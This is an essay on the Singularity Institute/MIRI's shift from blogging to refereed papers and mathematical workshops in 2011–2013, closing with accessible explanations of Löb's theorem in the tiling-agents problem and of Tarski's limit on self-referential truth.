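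The institute could not count on the attention Perelman received. Another commenter asked whether anyone would have noticed his proof if he had been just "some guy". Someone replied by citing Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian clerk whose letters to English mathematicians led to a career at Cambridge. The commenter was struck that Ramanujan had needed to write to only three of them, and took this as a sign that great scientists are easier to approach than people suppose. Someone else asked how many people like him had given up before they reached anyone, since history records only those who succeeded. Ramanujan also sent formulas, which a good mathematician could test with pencil and paper. Yudkowsky's essays would take a busy professor weeks to read, and the professor would then have to judge the arguments rather than check a calculation.

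Perelman was an exception. When he won the Fields Medal in 2006, a member of an open-access mailing list stressed that he had announced his results only through arXiv, and Harnad (2006) replied that most science and scholarship rests on peer review. A commenter on Less Wrong asked how many of the papers that appear only on arXiv are comparable to Perelman's. Others objected that journals reject or delay good work and prefer positive results, so a reader who ignores everything unpublished will get a distorted picture. Both objections are right, and a researcher can use both arXiv and journals. Khovanova's habit was to post a paper on arXiv, wait a week for comments and then send it to a journal.

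The institute's theory therefore had two kinds of check before 2011. Commenters could criticise whatever appeared on Less Wrong, often within hours, and a small group could argue over the rest in person or by email. The comments caught mistakes, as the exchange over Perelman shows. But the site reached few people who knew the academic literature, and most commenters had come to it because they liked its way of thinking.

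### Results too dangerous to publish

Quartz had said in November that he wanted to see, within 15 years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI that was good enough to stand beside the standard works in computer science. Muehlhauser liked the idea but said the textbook should not explain how to build a highly dangerous AI. He compared this to a scientist creating an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people, in which case most people would not want the instructions published.

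The staff had given Karnofsky much the same reason for avoiding patents and products. That reason could justify keeping work private, but not choosing blogs over journals, because a blog post reaches careless or malicious people sooner than a journal article does.

The argument that some ideas were too dangerous to publish also could not cover most of the institute's work. In the same video Muehlhauser listed some of its unsolved problems for anyone to take up, such as how an agent should make decisions when it can edit its own source code, and how an AI can keep consistent goals while its picture of the world changes. He also estimated that the institute had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", for which the thinking was complete, and asked strangers to help write them. The staff evidently did not consider those ideas too dangerous to publish.

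Some work did stay private, including some that Yudkowsky had done with Marcello Herreshoff, and it lacked the checks that the rest of the theory had. Dai's fear of a mistaken proof of safety applies most strongly to a proof that only a few friends have read. The institute could have reduced this risk by showing the work in confidence to a mathematician outside its circle, much as governments clear outside experts to review secret research. Secret work also earns no credit with donors, as Muehlhauser recognised in June 2012 when he joked that telling people "Eliezer did some work with Marcello that we can never tell you about" does not persuade most of them that an organisation can do research.

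### Did blogging recruit researchers?

The institute's defenders also valued blogging because it attracted people. Muehlhauser said in the video that the Sequences had created a large community, some of whose members were contributing to work on AI. Even Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* story had, to his surprise, brought in a fifth to a quarter of the money raised in the institute's 2011 summer appeal and several valuable new people.

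These were real successes, but mostly in finding readers and donors. Dai pointed out in November 2011 that several years of Less Wrong had not yet given the institute one full-time Friendly AI researcher. In March, when a commenter asked why the institute was not already writing journal articles, Yudkowsky answered that only he and Shulman could do it. In December, Muehlhauser's list of unwritten papers was long because the institute lacked people to write them, and it had just lost a researcher when he was promoted. Some of the interested people Shulman had mentioned were still working on doctorates, so it may have been too early to judge. Even so, the institute had been recruiting this way since 2006 and was still short of the particular people it needed.

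Papers also drew people to the subject. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", a journal article on how much humanity stands to lose by going extinct, had strongly influenced many of the people then working to reduce such risks. He thought Bostrom's article had brought in Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny. He was still collecting the evidence and did not have permission to share the rest, so nobody could properly compare papers with blog posts and private discussion. His own case was mixed, because he had considered talk of the Singularity rather silly until he came across the arguments of Yudkowsky and of two people who wrote for academic readers, Chalmers and I. J. Good, the statistician who described an intelligence explosion in 1965.

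### What Muehlhauser thought papers were for

By June 2012 the institute was producing papers steadily, but Alyssa Vance, a Less Wrong writer with a degree in mathematics, doubted that they were a good way to exchange ideas. In "Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum" she conceded that there were many reasons to publish papers, but complained that they are slow, that few people outside universities can get them, and that hardly anyone reads them. When Karnofsky published his long critique on Less Wrong, Yudkowsky answered at similar length in about three weeks, while a journal would have taken months or years. Vance could not recall ever being convinced by an informal philosophical argument in an academic paper, and most of the institute's recent papers contained such arguments, without experiments or theorems. She added that the institute's main ideas had originated on mailing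 lists and in conversations.

Muehlhauser agreed with much of this. He said that he no longer held the views in either of his 2011 posts, and that almost all discussion of Friendly AI happened outside papers. The day before, he had discussed it for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Christiano, and they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could because they shared so much unwritten background. He still wanted papers because they attracted busy people who use peer review to decide what to read, saved the staff from explaining everything in person, gave the institute some prestige, and showed that it could do serious research. Writing them also forced its writers to be clearer and to connect their claims to existing work. He contrasted papers with the published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, in which he thought every other paragraph could be read in five ways.

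Vance asked why the staff could not write careful blog posts with references. She suspected that most academics who dismissed the institute for lack of peer review would find another reason to do so if its work were peer reviewed. Muehlhauser replied that careful writing took most of the effort, that Yudkowsky found it very difficult, and that a writer who had done it might as well submit the result. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's difficulty was a reason for him to do it. They said that looking up earlier work would stop him from reinventing it, and that other researchers would see that nobody was too talented to cite sources. A reader replied that Muehlhauser and his research assistants had taken over that task. They could supply references for Yudkowsky's finished ideas, but an objection is most useful to the person still forming the theory.

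Vance and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much time revision takes. Vance knew a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year getting one paper accepted. Muehlhauser said that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals, but that the institute's staff could go elsewhere if an editor wanted 30 hours of changes they did not think would improve the paper. For two chapters of his own, he had used the reviewers' helpful comments, ignored the others, and ended up with significantly better papers. Being free to ignore comments saved him time, but it also weakened peer review as a check on his work, since authors tend to find the most serious criticisms the least helpful.

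His list of purposes did not include producing original research. He noticed this and decided not to add it, although he said that papers sometimes contained new results. The institute thus planned to use papers mainly to present work it had already done elsewhere, and their value would depend on whether strangers found that work impressive.

Another Less Wrong commenter, who tried to imagine refereeing one of the institute's papers, thought the institute was setting its standard too low and warned that a large number of low-impact articles would not help. The commenter said it should put its best idea into a framework that specialists already trusted, so that they could accept a strange premise for the sake of sound reasoning, and submit it to a prominent journal that sometimes prints unusual work. Meanwhile, the commenter thought, it should publish smaller, indisputable results in specialist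 journals to convince academics that its researchers were sane.

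## What did the institute do in 2011 and 2012 to publish more?

The institute made publishing research the first priority of a new strategic plan. It gave outside researchers a title and travel money, paid people by the hour to search the literature and polish drafts, and commissioned a paper from a philosopher. In 2012 its research fellows and associates published eight refereed papers, compared with five in all previous years. Associates wrote four of the eight, and Kaj Sotala, who joined the staff only late that year, was an author of three of the others. None of the eight appeared at a leading AI conference or in a leading AI journal.

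### The strategic plan

The institute had no written strategy until August 2011. Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had spent over a hundred hours on it as an intern, working with everyone in the organisation. Its first strategy was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, and the other two were to attract people and money and to run the organisation better. The staff planned to write down the open problems, then look at universities and at events such as the Math Olympiad and TopCoder's programming contests for people who could solve them.

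The institute's top priority for the next year was "public-facing research." The staff expected it to advance the mission directly and to make the institute more credible, which would help it raise money and attract talented collaborators. If donations held steady, the staff planned to invite four to eight more research associates. If donations rose by $500,000 and stayed at that level, they would also hire two full-time researchers, run a two-week summer course for olympiad contestants, hold workshops and offer large prizes for solving important problems.

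By the end of 2012 the institute had done several things from the more expensive list, some on a smaller scale. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced two new research fellows, Sotala and Alex Altair, and a week-long summer camp for young mathematicians that the institute had co-sponsored. The institute also held a workshop and awarded a $1,000 prize.

The plan set no target for the number of papers, which is one reason Karnofsky called its goals vague. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser judged the first priority a success because the institute had published more refereed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He acknowledged that some papers had been delayed until 2013. That April, MIRI (2013) described the plan's short-term goals as "largely accomplished".

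In the Less Wrong thread *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, one reader thought the plan needed more than papers and urged the institute to argue publicly with people who knew its ideas and still disagreed, such as Karnofsky, Robin Hanson and the mathematical physicist John Baez. The advice was good, because these critics could say exactly where the institute's case failed to convince them, while a journal's referees may never have heard of the institute. Karnofsky started that argument himself nine months later.

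### Research associates

The institute had launched its research associates programme by the summer of 2011. According to *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, a notice on Less Wrong, associates drew no salary, but the institute encouraged their work on Friendly AI by, for example, paying their travel to conferences where they presented it. A reader asked whether this was enough for them to work full time and was told that the institute could not afford that. The programme was attractive because it supported some extra research "with almost no increase in our funding levels".

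At least six people had held the title by the end of 2012. Daniel Dewey and Joshua Fox were already associates when the Singularity Institute announced four more that December:

- Bill Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with a doctorate in computer science.
- Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate who had worked with the institute from time to time since 2007.
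- Mihály Barasz, who had a master's degree in mathematics and worked at Google.
- Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student at the University of Vienna.

Sotala was probably an associate too before he joined the staff, since the institute had included his papers in its forecast for the year.

Hibbard was a surprising choice. Sixteen months earlier, at AGI-11, Yudkowsky had used Hibbard's plan to train machines to value human happiness as his main example of a dangerous mistake. Hibbard's appointment counts against the charge that the institute listened only to admirers, and it gave the institute an associate with the credentials its staff lacked. The other three had the kind of mathematical training that Shulman had looked for in 2011.

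The notice about the programme also led to a discussion of secrecy. One reader accepted that publishing could hasten the arrival of an unfriendly AI, but argued that it could also save the world if the problem was too hard for the institute's staff to solve alone. The reader thought it was too hard, judging by its apparent difficulty and the institute's output over ten years. On this argument, the institute's thin record was a reason to publish more.

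### What Muehlhauser had changed by May 2012

When Karnofsky's assessment appeared, Muehlhauser posted a comparison of the institute before September 2011, when he and Louie Helm joined the staff, with the institute as it then was. Much of it concerned management, such as a donor database and proper bookkeeping. The items that bear on research were these:

| Subject | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
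|---|---|---|
| Refereed papers | Very few | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |
| Who did the work | Almost entirely the staff | Mostly remote collaborators |
| Introduction to AI risk in plain language | The Sequences, at over a million words, or one book chapter by Yudkowsky | *Facing the Singularity*, an online series in several languages |
| Timeless decision theory | No account in the field's usual format and vocabulary | A philosopher under contract to write one |
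| Appearance of papers | Files exported from a word processor, some without an author's name | A standard template, with references checked |
| News for supporters | Very little | Monthly progress reports and three question-and-answer sessions |

He had also drawn up a bibliography of AI risk, a partial history of research on it, a list of articles the institute wanted written, and an annotated list of journals that might publish them. Each took him 10 to 25 hours. He had written a list of open research problems, one of the first tasks in the plan, in 16 hours.

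He found most of the remote collaborators through Less Wrong. He advertised for researchers who could search the literature, assess studies critically and summarise what they found, in fields from psychology to technological forecasting. Some of the paid research had nothing to do with AI. Pay started at $14 an hour for at least 20 hours a week. Applicants first had to review what psychologists knew about changing habits and say how it should affect the institute's rationality teaching. He later replaced this test with a shorter one because he thought the first had put off capable people.

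*The Singularity Institute is hiring remote editors* offered the same starting rate for the next stage, polishing second drafts, and told applicants that "only the product matters", whatever their age or credentials.

In May 2012 Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in development this way. He directed every step and would write the final drafts, but expected to contribute only 5% to 20% of the hours. For a 400-hour paper, he would work 20 to 80 hours and the rest would cost around $5,000 at the starting rate. That is cheap, and the method suits surveys, which mostly involve finding and summarising other people's work. It suits new theory much less well, because the person reading the literature also needs to notice which idea is missing. One reader of the monthly reports complained that the institute wrote "researched" when it had really just read about a subject, and warned that this would make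 it look like a group of cranks.

Muehlhauser published no refereed papers in 2012. By early 2013 he expected three: two book chapters and "Why We Need Friendly AI", a short article with Bostrom for *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers.

For the commissioned paper, Muehlhauser had hired Rachael Briggs, a philosopher whose papers on decision theory had twice been chosen for *The Philosopher's Annual*, a selection of the year's ten best articles. Briggs was to write an original philosophy paper explaining timeless decision theory and publish it in one of a few leading philosophy journals. Muehlhauser did not disclose the fee. This was close to what quartz and Karnofsky had wanted, since a respected specialist would submit the institute's best-known technical idea to referees with no reason to favour it. But the institute listed no paper by Briggs among its refereed papers for 2012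 or among those it expected in 2013. In September 2012 Altair, one of the two new fellows, was writing a paper on the same theory.

### Papers for the AGI conferences

The annual conference on AGI was the only regular venue where researchers took human-level AI seriously. Yudkowsky's and Dewey's papers had appeared there in 2011.

To encourage other people to submit to AGI-12, held in Oxford in December 2012, the institute also offered $1,000 for the best paper on how to develop safe designs or goals for AGI. It awarded the money to Hibbard for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", which proposed an agent that learns a model of its surroundings before acting on them, so that it has no chance to do harm while learning. His second paper at the conference described software that would simulate an AI design and show its designers the future the AI would try to bring about, so that they could look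 for dangers before building it. Dewey presented a theorem on how to combine decision theory with models of cause and effect.

All three were refereed papers by associates. Shulman was the only staff member the institute reported as speaking there. He gave a talk on whether people could use untrustworthy emulations of human brains to make trustworthy ones. The talk was in a special track on the impacts of AGI, and the organisers planned to choose papers from that track for a journal issue in 2013.

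The institute's policy for these conferences therefore worked, but mainly through the associates. The policy did little to answer the complaint that outsiders ignored the institute's work, because most people at an AGI conference already thought the subject worth studying.

### Two chapters for Springer

The other main outlet was *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection for which the institute had promised three chapters in the summer of 2011. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* traced the book, and a whole issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, to a paper on the singularity that the institute had helped David Chalmers write. Fox wrote one of the chapters with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had been a visiting fellow. Staff wrote the other two to explain the institute's case to academics.

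In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) reviewed the evidence for and against three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They listed what might slow progress, such as an end to the rapid improvement of computer hardware, and what might speed it up, such as larger datasets and advances in neuroscience, but did not predict a date. The second is that human-level AI would then have a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion, because a machine mind can run on more hardware, copy itself and edit its own code. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

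Most of these ideas were in Yudkowsky's two earlier chapters on AI, but a critic could now accept the first claim, reject the second and see what followed, without having to assemble the argument first as Goertzel did in 2010. Muehlhauser and Salamon said only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could be disastrous, which was a weaker claim than the one Goertzel had called the "Scary Idea". This made their chapter easier to defend but gave someone like Goertzel less reason to stop working on AGI.

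They improved the chapter partly by asking Less Wrong readers to criticise it. In December 2011 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), shared the opening in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*. One reader thought the first sentence, that humans may create human-level AI this century, said "so little" and suggested attributing the belief to many experts. The reader also wanted "AI" defined where it first appeared. The published version gives the full term before the abbreviation, but the cautious first sentence is almost unchanged.

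Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", is about what goals to give such a machine. They asked readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that demands a set of moral principles and will enforce them to the letter throughout the universe. Most familiar moral theories fail this test. If the rule is to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with beings that do nothing except enjoy a chemical stimulus. If the rule is to satisfy desires, it might alter people to want only what is easy to provide.

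Yudkowsky's AGI-11 paper had made the same general point, but Muehlhauser and Helm addressed positions that academics in machine ethics held. They added evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people do not have a simple set of values in their heads for a programmer to copy, and are often mistaken about their own motives. They recommended ideal preference theories, in which the right goals are those people would have under ideal conditions. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" is one of these theories, and here the institute used the academic name for them, as Muehlhauser had advised in March 2011. The chapter did not explain how a machine would work out the ideal preferences.

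### The forecast for 2012 and the result

The institute supported its claim about 2012 with a list of eight papers by its fellows and associates. Four of them came out that year and four slipped to 2013 or later, but four papers that were not on the list took their place:

| Paper | Where | Forecast for 2012 | Out in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Yes | Yes |
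| Sotala, "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds" | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | Yes | Yes |
| Sotala, "Coalescing Minds" | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | Yes | Yes |
| Yampolskiy and Fox, "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" | *Topoi* | Yes | Yes |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion" | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Yes | No |
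| Muehlhauser and Helm, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Yes | No |
| Yampolskiy and Fox, "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model" | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Yes | No |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" | *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* | Yes | No |
| Armstrong and Sotala, "How We're Predicting AI" | Beyond AI conference | No | Yes |
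| Dewey, "A Representation Theorem for Decisions About Causal Models" | AGI-12 | No | Yes |
| Hibbard, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" | AGI-12 | No | Yes |
| Hibbard, "Decision Support for Safe AI Design" | AGI-12 | No | Yes |

The total was therefore eight after all, and eight is more than five. Whether 2012 really beat all the earlier years depends on whose papers count:

| Papers counted | 2000–2011 | 2012 |
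|---|---|---|
| All papers by fellows and associates | 5 | 8 |
| The same, without Hibbard's two | 5 | 6 |
| Papers by fellows | 4 | 4 |
| Papers by fellows, without the two Sotala finished before joining the staff | 4 | 2 |
| Journal articles by fellows and associates | 0 | 4 |

Hibbard's papers may not count as the institute's output, because it announced his appointment only after the conference had accepted them. It had not paid him to write them, although the prize may have encouraged him. Sotala's two journal articles were already on the forecast when the institute hired him. His third paper, written with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has a better claim to count because it used 257 predictions about AI that two Singularity Institute researchers had collected.

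Shulman and Bostrom's article was the only refereed paper of 2012 by someone who had been a fellow all year. James Miller had praised it in November 2011, so it already existed when Muehlhauser took charge. The institute had expected four refereed papers from its staff in 2012, but publishers delayed the other three. Yudkowsky had no refereed paper that year. His chapter with Bostrom had been forthcoming since 2011, but the handbook containing it did not come out until 2014.

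The institute did not cause these delays, and counting by calendar year is unfair to anyone who publishes in edited books. Counting all twelve papers, the fellows and associates produced more than twice as much refereed work in about two years as in the previous eleven. Still, the claimed record year was stronger evidence of increased publishing by people interested in the institute's problems than by its staff. Karnofsky had complained about low output per staff member, which changed little that year.

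In December 2012, the Singularity Institute told supporters that it had published more than 30 research papers. Only 13 of its papers had been refereed by then, even counting Hibbard's. The rest were working papers and other unreviewed documents.

### Where the papers appeared

The most solid gain was the four journal articles, the institute's first. *Topoi* is an established philosophy journal, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had already devoted an issue to Chalmers's paper. The *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* was small and specialised. Readers of these journals were mostly philosophers and people interested in the nature of minds. None of the twelve papers appeared in a journal that AI researchers generally followed or at one of their large conferences.

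The subject of the institute's papers partly explains where they appeared. In 2012, reviewers at machine-learning conferences expected a new method with test results or a theorem about learning, and most of the institute's papers made arguments about systems that did not exist. Dewey's theorem and Hibbard's agent designs were closer to what AI researchers read, but Dewey and Hibbard presented them at the AGI conference.

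Yampolskiy and Fox's article in *Topoi* shows why the choice of venue mattered. They argued that research on AGI without careful safety design in advance was unethical, and proposed review boards that could stop dangerous projects. The boards would govern AI researchers, few of whom read *Topoi*. A commenter on Less Wrong objected that restricting careful researchers might let others build AGI first, and asked who would ensure that the regulators were trustworthy. AI researchers would have been well placed to pursue both points.

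Peer review also proved to be a limited check on the papers that went through it, because referees seldom recheck the data. Armstrong and Sotala reported that people had tended to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were writing in the 1950s or the 2000s, and that experts' predictions did not differ clearly from those of non-experts. If true, this helped the institute, because it gave laymen less reason to defer to AI researchers who thought AI was far off. MIRI later added a note to its announcement of the paper, warning readers that the findings rested on an error in the dataset.

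## Why did it turn to mathematical workshops, and what did they produce?

The institute turned to mathematics because it expected mathematicians to take up a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. Its essays and philosophical papers had rarely led strangers to work on its problems. The six workshops it held between November 2012 and December 2013 led to three main results, about whether a reasoning machine can trust its replacement, how a logical system can describe its own beliefs, and how programs that read each other's code can cooperate. Well-known mathematicians noticed one of these results within hours. None of the three had passed peer review by the end of 2013.

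### Why mathematics

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had bought the Summit, and it also took over the Singularity Institute's brand and web address. Muehlhauser said the payment would help the institute build up its technical research, and that he was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The staff then spent dozens of hours on strategy, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. In April 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, announced that it would do almost nothing except research and would give priority to mathematics, now that others were running the Summit and the rationality training.

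In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had done enough outreach to make research its main work. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were also taking up the subject, with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". The staff's lack of credentials therefore directly affected the plan, since MIRI was leaving it to universities to do the work that depended most on reputation.

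MIRI also reconsidered what kind of research to do. Much of its recent work was expository, setting out existing arguments clearly, as Muehlhauser and Salamon's Springer chapter had done. MIRI thought it had enough of this for the time being. It said these papers had been useful because thousands of people read them on its website and staff sent them to new contacts, "not because many people encounter our work in academic journals or books". This was a frank admission from an institute that had spent two years trying to publish in journals and books, although a referee's approval could still reassure a donor who read the paper online.

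It also planned to spend less on strategic research, meaning research on how AI is likely to develop and what people can usefully do about it. Few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers had trouble catching up because most of the analysis had never been written up clearly. The institute was partly to blame, because it had left many of its own finished ideas unwritten.

That left research on Friendly AI itself. MIRI divided this research into philosophy problems, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely, and mathematics problems, which somebody had already stated precisely. Its example of a philosophy problem was how to extrapolate human values, the subject of "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". MIRI hoped to turn philosophy problems into mathematics problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done in 1948 when he gave the vague idea of information a mathematical definition.

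MIRI's main argument for mathematics was that it could gain academic "traction" more easily. A paper on AI strategy draws on several fields, has to speculate, and rests on assumptions that other researchers may reject. A mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a well-stated problem and may want to solve it without thinking it important to the world. MIRI had just seen this happen when it posted a draft of its first result. Within hours, several professional mathematicians had commented, including Timothy Gowers, whose Polymath Project Muehlhauser had held up as a model in 2011.

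Proofs also suited an institute whose leading researcher had no degree, because readers could check a proof, such as de Blanc's, regardless of who wrote it. But checking a proof shows only whether the theorem follows from its assumptions, and a mathematician can confirm that without having an opinion on whether the theorem makes AI safer. Mathematics attracted outsiders because they could work on it without sharing the institute's concerns, so their interest was not an endorsement of those concerns.

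Muehlhauser gave another reason in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), saying he thought nobody else would start the technical work.

MIRI chose workshops over new staff because workshops were cheaper. It expected a week-long workshop for four to eight people to cost about $5,000, so a salary like Yudkowsky's in 2011 would have paid for sixteen. The staff could also try out different problems and people before hiring anyone. The workshops were meant to find researchers to employ, introduce others to the problems, and make progress on the problems themselves.

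### Who came

A one-week experiment in November 2012 prompted the workshop series. In it, Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with Yudkowsky and two of the institute's research associates, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz, both at Google. The participant counts below come from MIRI's *Research Workshops*, which lists affiliations but not job titles, so the university column includes students.

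| Dates | Place | Length | Participants | At universities or research institutes | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 8 days | 4 | 1 | Systems that reason about their own beliefs |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 22 days | 12 | 9 | Several open problems at once |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 8 | 6 | Self-modifying systems; probabilities for mathematical statements |
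| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 11 | 6 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 7 days | 11 | 9 | Reflective agents; probabilities for mathematical statements |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 7 days | 13 | 9 | Self-modifying systems; logic and probability |

The five workshops of 2013 drew 35 different people, 26 of them affiliated with a university or research institute. Fifteen had doctorates, including nine in mathematics and four in computer science. That was a large change from 2011, when Shulman conceded that the staff had no PhDs. But only three participants held faculty posts as assistant professors or above. The best known of these was John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, who attended in December. Most of the others were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or people working independently, and almost all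 were under 30.

Muehlhauser regarded this as a weakness, because older researchers would have known more of the related results, had better research habits, and had more practice writing papers for referees. A group with few publications of its own was unlikely to produce many quickly, which bears directly on the criticism of the institute's publication record.

The workshops attracted some people MIRI did not already know. From June to the end of 2013 it received 227 serious applications and considered 60 of them promising. Of those 60 applicants, 23 attended a workshop that year, and MIRI had had little or no contact with about half of the 23 before. MIRI was still inviting people with a strong mathematical background to apply after it had announced most of the participants for the Oxford workshop. Nate Soares, a programmer at Google, prepared for the December workshop by working through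 several textbooks on a reading list that MIRI had put online in March.

The workshops were also better than Less Wrong at finding full-time researchers. At the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time staff, but by March 2014 it had hired two more researchers to work on Friendly AI, according to MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014). Muehlhauser had hoped that other participants would continue the work independently, and was disappointed by how few did.

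The workshops also varied in how much they achieved. Only five people stayed for all three weeks in April, but all three main results advanced there. Muehlhauser thought the July workshop produced less per day. Its chief result was negative and concerned what the participants called scientific induction in mathematics. A reasoner might reasonably grow more confident in a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", as more cases are found to hold. One obvious way to handle this uncertainty is a rule designed to become certain of every true claim of this kind. The group proved that such a rule can end up giving a probability of zero to more complicated true claims, such as those stating that infinitely many numbers have some property.

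### Why a machine can't simply trust its successor

By 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had narrowed the institute's central question, how an AI can keep rewriting itself without losing its goals, to a problem in logic, which they described in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the name refers to a repeating pattern in which an agent builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then builds another.

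A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules, so precise that a computer can check any proof in it. Call one such system T, and suppose it includes ordinary arithmetic. A proof is a string of symbols, and arithmetic can encode such strings as numbers, so T can express claims about its own proofs. One might expect T to be able to prove that whatever it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can do so only where this adds nothing. Writing □φ for "T proves the sentence φ", his theorem is:

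If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for those sentences φ that it can prove anyway. If φ is the false sentence "0 = 1", then a system that could vouch for its own proofs would have to prove that 0 = 1. The proof of the theorem is short:

1. Assume that T proves (□φ → φ). Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves like this.
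2. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". T can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves "T proves ψ" as well, and therefore φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves (□ψ → □φ).
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves (□ψ → φ). But that is what ψ says, so T proves ψ.
4. T can check that proof too, so it proves □ψ, and from (□ψ → φ) it gets φ.

Suppose that a program called A runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. A has designed a faster program, B, which follows the same rule and also reasons in T. Installing B is itself an action, so A has to prove that it is safe. By reading B's code, A can prove that B acts only when T proves the action safe. But A needs to show that B's actions really will be safe, which requires the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" for every action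 B might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that principle only for actions it can already prove safe. A would therefore have to go through B's possible decisions in advance, and if it could do that, it would have little need of B.

The two programs apply identical standards, so there may be no reason to doubt B, and a human engineer would probably approve the replacement at once. But A's standard of proof doesn't allow it to make the same judgement.

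A can get round this by using a stronger system than B. If T₁ consists of T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true, then a program reasoning in T₁ can approve one reasoning in T. A program that starts at T₁₀ can approve a successor at T₉, which can approve one at T₈, but the tenth successor reasons in T itself and can't approve another that does the same. An AI meant to improve itself indefinitely would become a weaker reasoner with each replacement. The designers can't solve this by adding an axiom that everything the resulting system proves is true, including what it proves using that axiom. By Löb's theorem such a system proves every sentence, so it would prove every action safe.

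A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical guide to the paper, suggested a simpler solution. A could check that B will act only on proofs of safety in T, and that B will pass the same restriction on to its own successors. That would work, but the commenter recognized that none of the programs could ever improve the logic in which they reasoned. A would also be checking whether B follows a particular procedure, rather than whether the outcome will be safe.

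Yudkowsky brought a draft of the paper to the April workshop, rewrote much of it because of the progress made there, and released it in June. The paper took about two months of researchers' time. One of its partial solutions, the "infinite waterfall", came from work he had done between 2003 and 2009, partly with Herreshoff. So some of the institute's unpublished theory did become available for outsiders to check, at least four years after it was developed.

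Some of the reports from December explored how far a solution could go. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists one by Benja Fallenstein on an endless descending sequence of systems, each able to prove the next one consistent, and one by Yudkowsky called "The Procrastination Paradox". The paradox concerns an agent that must eventually press a button. Each version of the agent may leave the job to the next if it can prove the button will get pressed. If every version fully trusts its successor, each puts the job off and the button never gets pressed. A good theory therefore has to let an agent trust its successors enough to approve them, but not so much that it can rely on them forever.

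"Tiling Agents" was still an unrefereed draft on the institute's website at the end of 2013. That year Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next. Fallenstein and Soares published a related paper on the obstacle at the AGI conference in 2014. The problem persisted, and in *Understanding Trust* (2025) Demski, who had attended the July workshop, sketched some basic results of the kind Armstrong's point lacked, with Hsia and Rapoport. They recalled that Löb's theorem had seriously hindered the work on agents that must prove their actions correct.

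### A system that can describe its own beliefs

Probabilities were also the idea behind the result that caught Gowers's attention, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz. It starts from a limit that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski established in the 1930s. Suppose that a language able to express arithmetic contains a word True that works as one would expect, so that for every sentence φ,

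True(‘φ’) ↔ φ.

The language can then express a sentence G that means "G is not true". G would be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. Tarski concluded that no such language can contain its own definition of truth.

Logicians usually respond by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language, whose own truth must be defined in a third. Another response is to let sentences like G be neither true nor false. In the part of the paper that appears in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the four researchers objected that this leaves too much undefined for anyone interested in systems that reason about themselves, because many ordinary and useful claims are left without a truth value along with the paradoxes.

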